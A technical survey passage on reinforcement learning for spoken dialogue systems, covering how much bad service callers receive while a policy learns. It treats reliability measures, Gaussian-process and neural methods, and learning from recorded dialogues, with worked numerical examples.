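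Differences of this size occur in current systems. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents from three companies on simulated calls to a shop. The agents use large language models to talk with customers and change their orders. When the simulated callers had a range of accents instead of American ones, the share of completed tasks fell by 10 percentage points on average. It fell by 18 points for xAI's agent and 1 point for Google's. The voices were synthetic, so Ray and colleagues treat the result as indicative.

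Calculating the loss separately for each group would reveal such gaps, but it requires more data. If a group makes up a fifth of callers, the line has to take 1,250 calls to fill a 250-dialogue window for that group.

The safety loss also equates success with satisfaction, a simplification that Chang and colleagues acknowledge. A user can be satisfied even though the task failed, or dissatisfied even though it succeeded. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, ran simulated calls about electricity bills and checked what the agents had done. In 54.2% of the calls that the simulated caller judged successful, the agent had failed the task. For example, the agent might have told the caller that a payment was recorded without recording the right amount.

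A system can also be accurate but unpleasant to use. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) scores conversations separately for accuracy and for the caller's experience, which covers the timing and length of the agent's replies and whether they move the conversation forward. The most accurate of the twelve systems tested passed the accuracy test in about 50% of conversations and the experience test in under 1%. It took more than five seconds on average to reply when it had to look something up or change a record.

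### Reliability measures for current dialogue agents

Recent tests of dialogue agents put more weight on whether a system succeeds every time. A common measure is pass^k, which *DuplexWorld* (2026) defines as the probability that all *k* runs of a scenario succeed. Suppose one system succeeds 65% of the time at every task, while another always succeeds at 65% of tasks and always fails at the rest. Both have a success rate of 65%, but with *k* = 5, pass^k is 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.12 for the first system and 0.65 for the second. The measure matters to people who call about the same thing every week and want to know whether they can rely on the service.

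Bogavelli and colleagues ran each scenario five times and compared pass^k with the share of scenarios in which at least one run succeeded. The median gap was 44 points for accuracy. Meyer and colleagues found that, for the median system, 45 of 100 tasks had both a success and a failure within three attempts, though the background noise also changed between attempts.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues propose twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 language models, partly on written customer-service dialogues with an airline. They measure consistency of outcome by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate on each task. A task scores 0 if the agent completes it half the time and 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails, so a designer has to read this measure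 together with the success rate.

"Safety" here refers to harm, such as charging a customer the wrong amount or changing a booking without permission. Rabanser and colleagues score it as

Safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average, because good scores elsewhere could hide rare but serious harm. The formula can hide some of it too. An agent that commits the most severe violations in 2% of dialogues scores 0.98, and so does an agent that commits minor ones in 8%. A designer therefore needs a separate limit on severe violations. The same is true of the safety loss, which counts a failed restaurant search and a wrongly cancelled flight as one failed dialogue each.

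Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a pilot to full service. For a learning system, the operator would have to repeat the tests after updates, because an earlier pass is weak evidence of how a changed policy will perform. A pass also applies only to the conditions tested, as *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) points out about current benchmarks that score task completion. Meyer and colleagues found that agents completed 38.7% of calls with clean audio but only 8.6% with a television in the background.

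*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability, which includes the average time to detect a fault, the average time to repair it, and whether the operator can return to an earlier version. Slower detection and repair increase safety loss. Suppose an update cuts a restaurant line's success rate to 50% when the acceptable level is 65%, and the operator waits for 250 calls before judging the new policy. At 50 calls a night, the wait lasts five nights and results in 0.15 × 250 ≈ 38 more failed dialogues than at the acceptable level. If the operator has kept a copy of the previous policy, restoring it then stops the loss at once.

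## Choose an algorithm that needs fewer live dialogues

A system's safety loss grows with every call it takes while below the acceptable level, so an algorithm that learns more from each call can shorten that period. Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues (2010) proposed such an algorithm in *Gaussian Processes for Fast Policy Optimisation of POMDP-based Dialogue Managers*, and later researchers used it as a benchmark. In a simulated comparison by Gašić and Young, a Gaussian-process policy trained on 10,000 dialogues did about as well as a policy trained on 100,000 with the natural actor-critic, a standard algorithm.

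### Sharing experience between similar belief states

Suppose the system offers a Chinese restaurant when the probability that the caller wants Chinese food is 0.92, and the caller accepts. If the system keeps a separate average for each belief state, this success doesn't help it decide what to do when the probability is 0.80. Gaussian-process learning uses the success in both states because it assumes that similar belief states have similar Q-values.

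It treats each unknown Q-value as a random quantity with a normal distribution. The mean is the current estimate, and the variance measures how uncertain that estimate is. Before the first call, Gašić and Young set every mean to zero. A function called the kernel then fixes the initial variances and how strongly the Q-values in two belief states *b* and *b*′ are linked:

k(*b*, *b*′) = *p*² · exp(−*d*² / 2ℓ²)

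Here *d* is the distance between the two belief states, *p*² is the variance of each Q-value before the system has any data, and ℓ sets how quickly the link weakens with distance. Gašić and Young used *p* = 4 and ℓ = 5. They also added a second term for discrete features, which the example below omits. The formula applies when the action is the same in both states. For different actions they set the link to zero, so making an offer gives the system no information about the value of confirming.

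When a dialogue ends, the return from each turn onwards serves as a noisy measurement of the Q-value of the action taken there. Bayes' rule combines these measurements with the starting assumptions:

estimate = **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**R**

variance = *p*² − **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**k**

**R** lists the returns so far, K holds the kernel values between all pairs of past turns, and **k** holds the kernel values between those turns and the state in question. I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the noise variance, which Gašić and Young set to 5² = 25.

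Call the state with Chinese at 0.92 state A and the one at 0.80 state B, and suppose they are 3.3 apart, so that the kernel value between them is 12.8, or 80% of 16. The accepted offer in A has a return of 20 − 1 = 19. With only one past turn, the matrix is the single number 16 + 25 = 41, and the new estimates are

A: 16 × 19 / 41 ≈ 7.4

B: 12.8 × 19 / 41 ≈ 5.9

The variance falls from 16 to 16 − 16²/41 ≈ 9.8 in A and to 16 − 12.8²/41 ≈ 12.0 in B. Suppose the system then makes an offer in B and the caller hangs up, for a return of −1. The table gives the estimated value of an offer in each state, with its standard deviation.

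| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any call | 0 ± 4.0 | 0 ± 4.0 |
| After the success in A | 7.4 ± 3.1 | 5.9 ± 3.5 |
| After the failure in B | 6.0 ± 2.8 | 3.7 ± 2.8 |

Without the link, the estimate for B would have stayed at 0 after the success and dropped to about −0.4 after the failure. The link can also mislead if most callers in state B reject offers, because the success in A then makes the estimate for B too high until more failures come in. Gašić and Young report that the choice of kernel has little effect on the final policy but does affect how fast the system learns, which matters more to early callers.

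### Exploring where the estimates are uncertain

Because each estimate comes with a variance, the system can explore without picking actions blindly. At each turn it draws one value from each action's distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. In state A after the first success, the estimated value of making an offer is 7.4 ± 3.1, and that of asking for confirmation, which the system has never tried, is 0 ± 4. If these were the only two actions, the system would ask for confirmation on about 7% of visits. As calls accumulate, the distributions narrow and the system explores less, without needing a preset schedule.

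In practice the variances are too small. They depend on how often the system has visited similar states, not on how the dialogues there turned out. In Gašić and Young's simulations, a system that used the variances unchanged learned quickly but settled on an inferior policy. Gašić and Young therefore tripled the standard deviations during training, which in the example would raise the share of confirmations from 7% to 31%. Exploration still inconveniences callers, but the simulated users had clearly better dialogues during training than under random exploration. The final policies were almost equally good.

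Daubigney, Gašić and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty management for on-line optimisation of a POMDP-based large-scale spoken dialogue system*, looked for a way to explore that would avoid actions likely to be harmful. Their baseline usually took the action with the highest estimate, but on a small share of turns it took the action with the highest variance. This can expose callers to a bad action again and again, as long as it is slightly less certain than the rest. Their best alternative, the confident-greedy policy, takes the action with the highest value of

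estimate + α × standard deviation

Suppose the estimated values are 7.4 ± 3.1 for making an offer, 4.0 ± 3.2 for confirming and −6.0 ± 3.5 for asking for the restaurant's name. On an exploring turn, the baseline asks for the name because that estimate is the least certain. With α = 1, the confident-greedy scores are 10.5, 7.2 and −2.5, so the system makes the offer.

In simulation, this kind of exploration needed about 150 dialogues to learn a policy as good as the one the baseline learned in about 600. Late in training, the average reward on the training dialogues was about 12, compared with 10 for the baseline. That difference is equivalent to two turns per dialogue, or ten percentage points of success. Daubigney and colleagues acknowledge that the system will still choose bad actions, only less often. They also picked α by trying out values in simulation, and a company that did the same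 on a live line would expose its callers to the values that worked badly.

### Storing fewer points

The matrix K has a row for every turn of every past dialogue, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of rows. A thousand six-turn dialogues give 6,000 rows, and doubling the number of dialogues multiplies the computation by eight. Gašić and Young avoid this by keeping a dictionary of representative turns. The system adds a new turn only if it cannot closely reproduce that turn's kernel values from those of the turns already stored.

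If the dictionary holds only the offer in state A, the system adds the offer in state B if 16 − 12.8²/16 = 5.76 exceeds a threshold. Gašić and Young set the threshold at 0.1, so the system would store both offers. As the dictionary fills up, combinations of stored turns cover a growing share of new turns. After about 1,000 live calls, the dictionary held 1,132 points. Raising the threshold to 1 made it much smaller and hardly affected performance.

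Lipton and colleagues could not get Gaussian processes to work on their film-booking task. Memory use had grown sharply by the tenth batch of 50 dialogues. They partly blamed their 268 state features, but they had not tried a dictionary of this kind. Su and colleagues also had 268 features, on the restaurant task, and their Gaussian-process policy learned quickly, so the number of features cannot be the whole explanation. They still doubt that the method can support a commercial system covering many subjects, because computation grows with the number of stored points.

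### The live trials of 2011 and 2013

In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues (2011) tested the method in a live telephone system that covered about 400 restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge. To keep the learning problem small, they reduced the belief state to four features and allowed 11 summary actions. The system started with a random policy and updated it after every call. Over 24 days, 252 paid callers gave feedback on 2,960 calls.

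The researchers separately tested a random policy on 114 calls. Callers rated 36.3% of these calls successful, and the system supplied everything the task required in 17.7%. In an early call of the trial itself, a caller asked whether a pub allowed children, and the system gave the pub's phone number. Near the end of the same call, the system said the caller was looking for a French restaurant.

After 680 calls, the success rate over the latest 400 was statistically indistinguishable from that of a policy trained to convergence on a simulator, which callers rated successful in 85.7% of 466 test calls. A line with 50 calls a night would need two weeks to take that many. A window of 400 calls conceals how the first few hundred went, but a rough estimate is possible. If the success rate rose in a straight line from 36.3% to an acceptable level of 65% over the first 400 calls, the safety loss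 would be

½ × 0.287 × 400 ≈ 57

or 57 more failed calls than at the acceptable level. That figure relies on the callers' own ratings. Even the simulator-trained policy supplied everything the task required in only 63.7% of calls, so on this stricter measure it would count as unsafe too.

Gašić and colleagues then left the 2011 system learning, and its success rate rose and fell in a cycle of about 1,500 calls instead of settling. They traced much of this to the ratings, since callers had marked 57% of the incomplete dialogues as successful. In simulation, wrong rewards in 30% of dialogues did more damage than speech-understanding error rates of up to 50%. An algorithm that relies heavily on a few dialogues is easily misled when some of the ratings are wrong.

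Gašić, Breslin and colleagues (2013) describe the second trial in *On-line policy optimisation of Bayesian spoken dialogue systems via human interaction*. The trial used the version of the restaurant task with 129 features and 16 actions. This time the system learned only from the 1,081 of 1,274 calls in which the caller's rating agreed with a check against the assigned task. The average reward rose smoothly to the level of a policy trained on 10,000 simulated dialogues, with no sign of the earlier cycle.

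The live-trained policy reached its 96.8% success rate in a separate test, for which the researchers turned exploration down to its unscaled level. The figure therefore reflects the service that later callers could expect, and is weak evidence of the service during training. For the training calls, the researchers plot only an average over 400 dialogues, which smooths out the worst period. A commercial line could not filter its calls in the same way, because ordinary callers have no assigned task to check against. Gašić and Young add that a real application could not count on asking users for feedback after every dialogue.

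### Learning while another policy serves the callers

In both trials, the policy that was learning also handled the calls. *Sample Efficient On-Line Learning of Optimal Dialogue Policies with Kalman Temporal Differences* (Pietquin, Geist and Chandramohan, 2011) separates these jobs through off-policy learning, in which a simple hand-written policy handles the calls while the algorithm learns a better policy from those dialogues.

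Kalman temporal differences borrows a technique that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy radar readings. The hidden quantities here are the parameters θ from which the system computes its Q-values, and each reward is a reading. Before each reward arrives, the algorithm predicts it from the current parameters, and it then corrects them in proportion to the error:

θ(new) = θ(old) + gain × (reward − predicted reward)

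The gain is large while the parameters are uncertain and shrinks as data accumulate. For one parameter of variance 16, measured directly with a noise variance of 25, the gain is 16/41 ≈ 0.39, the same fraction as in the two-state example above. But the Kalman method assumes the parameters drift a little at every step, so the uncertainty never quite disappears and the policy can follow gradual changes in how callers behave.

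Pietquin and colleagues tested this on a simulated restaurant task with three slots and 13 actions. The algorithm learned a near-optimal policy from 500 turns, or about 100 dialogues. Two other data-efficient methods needed at least about 5,000 turns to run reliably, although they ended up with slightly better policies. Standard Q-learning had not matched the hand-written policy after 50,000 turns.

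Callers would still have been exposed to some of the learning, because the hand-written policy had to take random actions now and then. Without these, the recordings would contain no evidence about the alternatives. Rules kept the random actions reasonable, for example by forbidding the system to confirm a slot it had never asked about. Callers also get no benefit from the new policy until it takes over, and then they depend on a policy that has never handled a call. Daubigney and colleagues, who preferred to learn with the policy in use, remark that it is not obvious how to identify the right moment to switch.

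### Starting from what another domain has taught

A Gaussian process needs starting estimates, and they do not have to be zero. A company with a working restaurant line could use its Q-values as the starting estimates for a hotel line, since confirming a doubtful area is much the same problem in both. If the restaurant line values a certain offer at 10, and the first such offer on the hotel line fails with a return of −1, the new estimate is

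10 + (16/41) × (−1 − 10) ≈ 5.7

The offer's estimated value is still high enough that the system keeps making the offer after one unlucky call. How quickly new calls correct a mistaken value depends on its starting variance. With a starting variance of 4 instead of 16, the estimate would fall only to 8.5. If the designer sets the variance of the transferred values too low, new callers encounter more of the old system's mistakes.

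*Dialogue manager domain adaptation using Gaussian process reinforcement learning* (2016) tests this by using a generic policy as the prior for policies in particular domains. In simulation, the generic prior greatly improved performance early in learning. This held even for a prior trained on few dialogues, and for the worst of ten training runs. Starting from the generic prior did not make the final policies worse. Transfer can also help when a company adds to an existing service. *Incremental on-line adaptation of POMDP-based dialogue managers to extended domains* (Gašić, Kim and colleagues, 2014) builds on earlier work that extended the kernel to cover a new slot, so that the system could use its knowledge of the existing slots when talking about the new one.

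Of the methods so far, this one helps the first caller most, because it raises the success rate before any learning has taken place. However, it requires a related system that already works, and that system had to learn from its own callers or simulator.

### Neural networks that reuse dialogues and limit each change

A neural network stays the same size however many dialogues it learns from, so it suits a service with many callers. But networks usually need more dialogues, and they can be unstable, as Su and colleagues found with the deep Q-network. Their two remedies, TRACER and eNACER, are policy-based methods, in which the network outputs a probability for each action and training raises the probability of actions that led to better returns than expected.

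Both algorithms use experience replay. They keep up to 1,000 past dialogues and draw 64 at random for each update, so one call can contribute to many updates. The difficulty is that an older version of the policy conducted those dialogues. To correct for this, the algorithm multiplies the rewards by an importance weight:

weight = probability of the action under the current policy / probability when the system took it

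If the old policy made an offer with probability 0.25 and the current one would do so with probability 0.5, the weight is 2. Weights multiply over a dialogue, so six such turns give 2⁶ = 64, and one old dialogue could dominate the update. Su and colleagues therefore limit each weight to between 0.8 and 1.0, which keeps the product over six turns between about 0.26 and 1. This steadies training, but the weights then only partly correct for the difference between the policies.

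TRACER (trust region actor-critic with experience replay) also limits how far an update can move the policy. It limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how different two probability distributions are) between the new policy and a running average of earlier ones. If an update would exceed the limit, the algorithm removes just enough of the update to stay within it. Su and colleagues set the limit at 0.01. If a policy confirms half the time and offers half the time, a divergence of 0.01 corresponds to one of those actions rising from 50% to about 57%. The algorithm applies the limit to an approximation, so the figure is only a guide.

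This limit helps keep a single bad call from changing what every later caller hears. But the system updates after every two dialogues, so small steps in the wrong direction can still add up. The limit also slows recovery from a bad policy.

eNACER, short for episodic natural actor-critic with experience replay, changes the direction of each update. Ordinary training measures a step by how much it changes the network's weights, although equal changes in weights can have very different effects on behaviour. Suppose a policy has one weight θ and makes an offer with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). Raising θ from 0 to 1 lifts that probability from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 4 to 5 lifts it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. The natural gradient allows for this by measuring a step in terms of the action probabilities:

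natural gradient = F⁻¹ × ordinary gradient

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the action probabilities are to each weight. In the one-weight policy it is 0.25 at θ = 0 and about 0.018 at θ = 4, so dividing by it gives a much larger step where the policy barely responds. Computing F for a network with about 42,000 weights would take a lot of computation, so eNACER estimates the natural gradient from whole dialogues by least squares. eNACER adds replay to the same natural actor-critic algorithm that needed 100,000 dialogues in Gašić and Young's comparison.

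Su and colleagues compared these algorithms, each trained from scratch on the restaurant task with simulated users and no recognition errors. The Gaussian process learned quickly and was relatively stable, and eNACER was about as good. TRACER did worse than both but better than the basic actor-critic, with or without replay. The absence of errors probably favored the neural networks. When the researchers later pre-trained TRACER on recorded dialogues and tested it with noisy input, its performance fell faster than they had expected the Gaussian process's to fall.

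The delay before learning starts matters more for safety than the ranking. The networks that used replay did not update until they had collected 192 samples. For TRACER and eNACER, a sample is a whole dialogue, so the first 192 callers on a live line would all have spoken to an untrained network. If that network did as well as the random policy in the 2011 trial, it would add 0.287 × 192 ≈ 55 failed calls to the safety loss before learning started. For the deep Q-network, a sample is a single turn, so it could start updating after about 32 six-turn dialogues.

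### Neural networks with a measure of uncertainty

A standard network gives a single Q-value for each action, with no measure of how reliable it is. Lipton and colleagues added one by giving every weight its own normal distribution. At each turn, their system draws a complete set of weights, uses it to compute the Q-values and takes the action with the highest one. Where the data determine the Q-values closely, they vary little between draws. Elsewhere they vary more and the system explores, much as it does when it samples from a Gaussian process. Another way to estimate uncertainty is to use dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Some teaching schemes use this estimate to decide when a teacher should step in.

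After 20,000 simulated film-booking dialogues, the best version of the Bayesian network succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 26.9% for a deep Q-network that explored at random. When Lipton and colleagues kept adding slots during training, the best version of the Bayesian network reached 71.2% and the deep Q-network 35.0%. They then tested policies in 398 dialogues with people recruited from their own organisations. The Bayesian network did significantly better than the deep Q-network on the full task and after slots were added, but no better before they were added.

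All these policies started with 100 dialogues from a crude rule-based system that succeeded only 18.3% of the time. Without those dialogues, neither the Bayesian network nor any of the alternatives ever booked a film. A system that has never seen a success is uncertain about everything, so it can't use its uncertainty to decide what to explore.

### Why the first callers still get bad service

Chen and colleagues argued in 2017 that efficient learning is not enough to make a dialogue system safe, and the evidence supports them for systems that learn from scratch. A Gaussian process that starts with equal estimates and equal variances picks its first actions uniformly at random, and so does Lipton and colleagues' network before its head start. Su and colleagues, who designed two of the faster algorithms, agree that no algorithm avoids this.

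A faster algorithm reduces the safety loss but doesn't make the first call any more likely to succeed. If a system's success rate starts at 36.3% and climbs in a straight line to an acceptable 65%, the loss is about 86 failed calls when the climb takes 600 calls and about 22 when it takes 150. In both cases, the first call has about a 64% chance of failing.

Still, needing 150 calls instead of 600 may let a company keep the public from using the system while it performs badly. The company could pay people to make the first 150 calls, as the Cambridge researchers did for whole trials, and open the line once the success rate was acceptable. Nobody could afford to do this with an algorithm that needed 100,000 dialogues. Performance might still drop once the public started calling, so the company would have to measure the success rate again from the first public call.

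## Start from recorded dialogues or a pretrained language model

A faster algorithm still leaves the first callers with an untrained policy. But many companies have recordings of calls that human operators or an older system handled well, and a new policy can learn from these before it takes a call. In 2017, Su and colleagues tried this with 720 dialogues between paid callers and a restaurant system that already worked well. They used 480 of the dialogues for training and the rest to check the result. They trained policies to imitate the recordings before reinforcement learning began, kept the recordings as a permanent store of examples during learning, or did both.

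### Imitating the recorded actions

To imitate a recording, the network takes the belief state at each turn and outputs a probability for each of its 14 actions. Training then raises the probability of the action that the recorded system took, by reducing the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log(probability of the recorded action)

Suppose the recorded system confirmed the food. If the network gives confirming a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it gives only 0.05, the loss is 3.0. The loss doesn't depend on the reward, so the network learns that the system confirmed but not whether this helped the caller.

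In 2016, Su and colleagues trained a small network with about 2,600 weights on 720 recorded dialogues. On recordings held back from training, it scored 97.7 out of 100 for choosing the type of reply, 92.5 for choosing what information to offer, and 87.4 for choosing which slot to ask about. They suspected the last score was lowest because speech recognition had worked well in the recordings, so the system had made many offers and asked few questions.

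Small errors add up over a dialogue. If a policy picks the recorded action on 95% of turns, it departs from the recordings at least once in about 26% of six-turn dialogues (1 − 0.95⁶). A departure can lead to a belief state for which the recordings contain no example to follow.

Reinforcement learning can fill some of these gaps. When the 2016 policy then learned from 6,000 simulated dialogues, its success rate rose by 1% to 8%, depending on the semantic error rate. The gains were generally largest at high error rates, where conditions differed most from the recordings and the policy learned to double-check what the caller wanted.

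### The 2016 trial with paid callers

Su and colleagues also let the imitating policy learn from 200 dialogues with paid callers. They then turned learning off and tested the policy with and without this extra training, on 110 dialogues each.

| | Imitation alone | With 200 learning dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 94.5 ± 2.2% | 98.2 ± 1.2% |
| Quality rating, 0 to 5 | 3.97 ± 0.12 | 4.04 ± 0.12 |

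The ± figures are one standard error. The success rates correspond to six failures and two failures. If the policies were equally good, eight failures would split at least this unevenly more than a quarter of the time. The difference between the rates is 3.7 points, with a standard error of

√(2.2² + 1.2²) ≈ 2.5

so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 9 points. The trial is compatible with a useful improvement and with none. It would take about 400 test dialogues per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

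The test was large enough to show that imitation gives a good start. With 104 successes in 110 dialogues, the true success rate is unlikely to be below 88%, far above the 65% and 69.5% that the Shanghai researchers later treated as acceptable. But the callers had assigned tasks, and the researchers who ran the test considered only dialogues in which the caller's rating agreed with an automatic check. They also gave no success rate for the 200 learning dialogues, so it is unclear whether service got worse while the policy was learning.

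### Why service can get worse when reinforcement learning takes over

In the 2017 simulations, the imitating policy started at a reasonable level, got worse when reinforcement learning began, and had passed its starting level after about 400 dialogues. If a policy starts at an acceptable success rate of 65%, falls in a straight line to 45% over 200 dialogues and climbs back in a straight line over the next 200, the safety loss is ½ × 0.20 × 400 = 40 additional failed dialogues.

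Live callers would also have had to put up with exploration. Su and colleagues again started with a 30% chance of a random action at each turn. In the 2016 simulations they had used 10%, because the policy was already good. Even at 10%, with 14 actions to choose from, about 44% of six-turn dialogues would include at least one action the policy did not rate best.

Su and colleagues guessed that the decline happened because the weights learned by imitation were very different from the best weights for reinforcement learning. They did not test this, which is hard to do because two networks can have very different weights and still behave alike.

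Later researchers have mostly looked at the critic. The algorithm that declined was an actor-critic, in which the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates the expected return from each belief state. After each turn, the algorithm computes

advantage = reward + value of next state − value of present state

using the critic's estimates. A positive result makes the actor more likely to repeat the action, and a negative one makes it less likely. The imitation loss trains only the actor, so the critic's first estimates are arbitrary.

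Suppose the system is right to confirm the food. It loses 1 point for doing so and moves from a state worth 12 points to one worth 13. With a correct critic, the result is −1 + 13 − 12 = 0, and the policy does not change. If an untrained critic values the two states at 3 and −2, the result is −1 − 2 − 3 = −6, and training makes this good confirmation less likely.

Tests outside dialogue support this explanation. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that performance quickly deteriorated when only the actor was pretrained, and attributes this to the critic's random values. Pretraining the critic too did not always prevent a drop, because its estimates could still be inaccurate. *Policy Decorator* (2024) also attributes early declines to an untrained critic, and adds that long tasks make these declines worse, especially if the reward is sparse.

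*Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) attributes the drop to the actor and critic changing together. The actor's rapid changes make the critic's estimates out of date, and the critic's changing estimates mislead the actor. Updating the critic more often for each new piece of experience reduced the drop. Adding an imitation term to the training loss eliminated it, but could limit how good the policy eventually became.

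The critic therefore seems more likely than the weights to cause the decline, though nobody has run the decisive test on a dialogue system. Results from Su and colleagues are consistent with this. Their eNACER algorithm has no separate critic, and they describe it as starting well after imitation and then learning slowly, with no mention of a decline. An operator could test the idea easily by keeping the imitating policy fixed for the first few hundred calls while only the critic learns from them.

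### Keeping the recordings in use

Su and colleagues had already tried an imitation term. They put the recordings in a replay store of their own, which the system never overwrote, and drew 64 examples from it at every update, as many as it drew from new experience. The system then minimised a combined loss:

total loss = −J(θ) + λ₁L(θ) + λ₂‖θ‖²

θ is the network's weights, J is the expected return and L is the imitation loss on the 64 recorded examples. The last term penalizes large weights to keep the network from overfitting those examples. They set λ₁ to 10 and λ₂ to 0.01. They had scaled the returns to between −1 and 1, so a λ₁ of 10 makes imitation count heavily.

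Used alone, the store of recorded dialogues made learning from scratch faster, but it cannot help the first callers, who still speak to an untrained network. The best result came from imitating the recordings first and then continuing to use them. TRACER showed a similar pattern. With the recordings, it avoided poor early performance and kept learning quickly. The combined loss does not fit the way eNACER is trained, and imitating the recordings in a separate step after each update did not improve eNACER.

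If the recordings contain mistakes, the imitation term encourages the new policy to copy them. For example, if the old system always confirmed the area, even when the caller had given it clearly, the term keeps pushing the new policy to ask the same unnecessary question. A designer could reduce λ₁ as live experience accumulates, but this risks bringing back the decline.

Lipton and colleagues gave their film-booking system a head start by putting 100 rule-generated dialogues into its ordinary replay store, without training the network to copy the actions. Only about 18 of those dialogues would have ended in a booking, but these contained the 40-point reward for success.

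Q-learning then spreads that reward backwards. If there is no discount and a stored dialogue ends with a successful booking, the last action gets a value of about 40. The action before it leads to a state worth 40 but carries a penalty of 1 for the extra turn, so its value is 39, the one before that is 38, and so on. A policy that picks the highest-valued action in each state can then reach a booking, and can do so in fewer turns than the rules took.

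With 1,000 stored dialogues instead of 100, the system learned quickly but ended up with a worse policy. Lipton and colleagues suggest discarding the stored dialogues once the policy reaches a certain level. Their system also trained only after each round of 50 dialogues, so in live use the first 50 callers would have spoken to a network that had not yet learned from the stored successes.

### Learning wholly from logs

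In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from logged dialogues and their rewards without new calls, so callers are not exposed to its mistakes while it learns. Unlike a system trained by imitation, it can learn to prefer the recorded actions that worked best. But it can also learn to prefer actions even when the recordings contain no good evidence that they work.

The cause is again the bias towards overestimated actions. When the system learns from live calls, this error tends to correct itself, because the system takes the overrated action and gets a poor return. It can't try the action when learning from a fixed set of logs, so the action's value stays too high. The mistake shows up only when the system starts taking calls, and the system may then repeat it with every caller.

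Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2008), in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets*, faced this problem with 1,683 recorded dialogues from eight flight-booking systems. The policy chose among 74 actions, and 61% of the system's turns were in states that occurred only once in the data. To estimate Q-values in such states, the researchers described each state by up to 1,282 features and gave each feature a weight for every action.

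The tests used simulated callers who wanted a single or return flight. A system got 25 points for each of four slots it filled and another 25 for confirming it, and lost a point for each action. The highest possible score was 197. A policy trained only to maximise reward scored 34.9, compared with 138.3 for one trained by imitation.

The low-scoring policy repeatedly asked for details that callers had already given, and tended to choose closing actions near the start of the dialogue. Henderson and colleagues suspected that the original systems had taken these actions mainly in dialogues that were going well. For example, a goodbye is followed by a good score because the booking is already complete. The algorithm attributes the score to the goodbye, so the new policy says goodbye to callers who have not booked anything.

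Such choices lead to states unlike any in the recordings, where the estimates are even less reliable. The estimates are also wrong because they are based on how the recorded systems would have continued the dialogue after this action, but the new policy behaves differently on later turns too.

To keep the policy within familiar states, Henderson and colleagues assumed a fixed, fairly low return *u* for unfamiliar ones. If an action leads to a familiar state with probability P, its expected return is

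P × Q + (1 − P) × *u* = *u* + P × (Q − *u*)

They took P to be roughly proportional to how often the recorded systems chose the action in similar states. Since *u* is the same for every action in a given state, the policy can simply take the action with the highest value of

S × (Q − *u*)

where S is the probability that a recorded system would have chosen it. The table applies this to three actions, with invented numbers.

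| Action | S | Q | Score if *u* = 0 | Score if *u* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | 0.50 | 12 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Offer | 0.30 | 16 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Say goodbye | 0.01 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Goodbye has the highest Q-value, but the policy excludes it because the recorded systems almost never said it at this point. The choice between confirming and offering depends on *u*. With a very low *u*, the policy always takes the most common action, as imitation does.

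The best version set *u* at 10 points below the estimated return for ending the dialogue at once. It chose a different action from the imitating policy on about a quarter of turns and scored 140.3, which was 2 points higher, a small but statistically significant gain. Most of the benefit came from imitation, which already beat the original systems' average of 127.1 when the researchers ended every dialogue at the first flight offer. Henderson and colleagues explain that imitating eight systems works like a majority vote, which removes mistakes that only one of them makes.

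A test with people is more encouraging. Lemon, Georgila and Henderson adapted the learned policy to tourist information and tested it with 18 people in 180 dialogues (*Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users*). Henderson and colleagues report that users believed they had completed their task in 81.8% of dialogues with the learned policy, compared with 67.6% with a hand-written one. The test did not include a policy trained by imitation alone, so it is stronger evidence for learning from recordings in general than for the reward-based part.

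### What CASPI adds

Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2021), in *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue*, combine a limit on how far the new policy may move with a way to work out which recorded turns mattered. Their method, CASPI, aims for a guarantee of this form:

Pr(V(new) ≥ V(old) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

V is the expected return, "old" is the policy that produced the recordings, ζ is the largest acceptable loss and δ is the maximum chance of exceeding it. If V were the success rate, the old policy succeeded 70% of the time, and ζ and δ were both 0.05, there would be at most a 5% chance that the new policy fell below 65%. A designer of a safe dialogue system would want this kind of guarantee.

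CASPI limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old one, so that the new policy cannot put most of its probability on actions the old one rarely took. The old policy is the behaviour of a group of people whose action probabilities are unknown, so CASPI has to estimate them from the recordings, and errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee. The experiments measure average scores but not how often a new policy does worse than the bound allows.

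The second part of CASPI learns a separate reward for each turn. In ordinary imitation, copying a goodbye counts as much as copying a booking, and goodbyes appear in almost every dialogue. CASPI first trains ten imitating models on different parts of the data and collects their replies at many stages of training, to get both good and poor ones. An automatic measure then scores each resulting dialogue for correct information, answered requests and fluent wording.

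A further network then looks at pairs of these dialogues. It gives every turn a reward between 0 and 1 and adds them up to get a total R for each dialogue. Training adjusts the rewards until

R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

is close to the first dialogue's share of the pair's automatic scores. Turns that tend to appear in better dialogues end up with higher rewards.

In one train-booking example, asking for the day received a reward of 0.06, offering to book 0.13, making the booking 0.23 and saying goodbye 0.02. When these rewards are used to weight imitation, the booking counts much more than the goodbye. This addresses the error in the flight-booking experiment, where closing actions got credit for successes produced by earlier turns.

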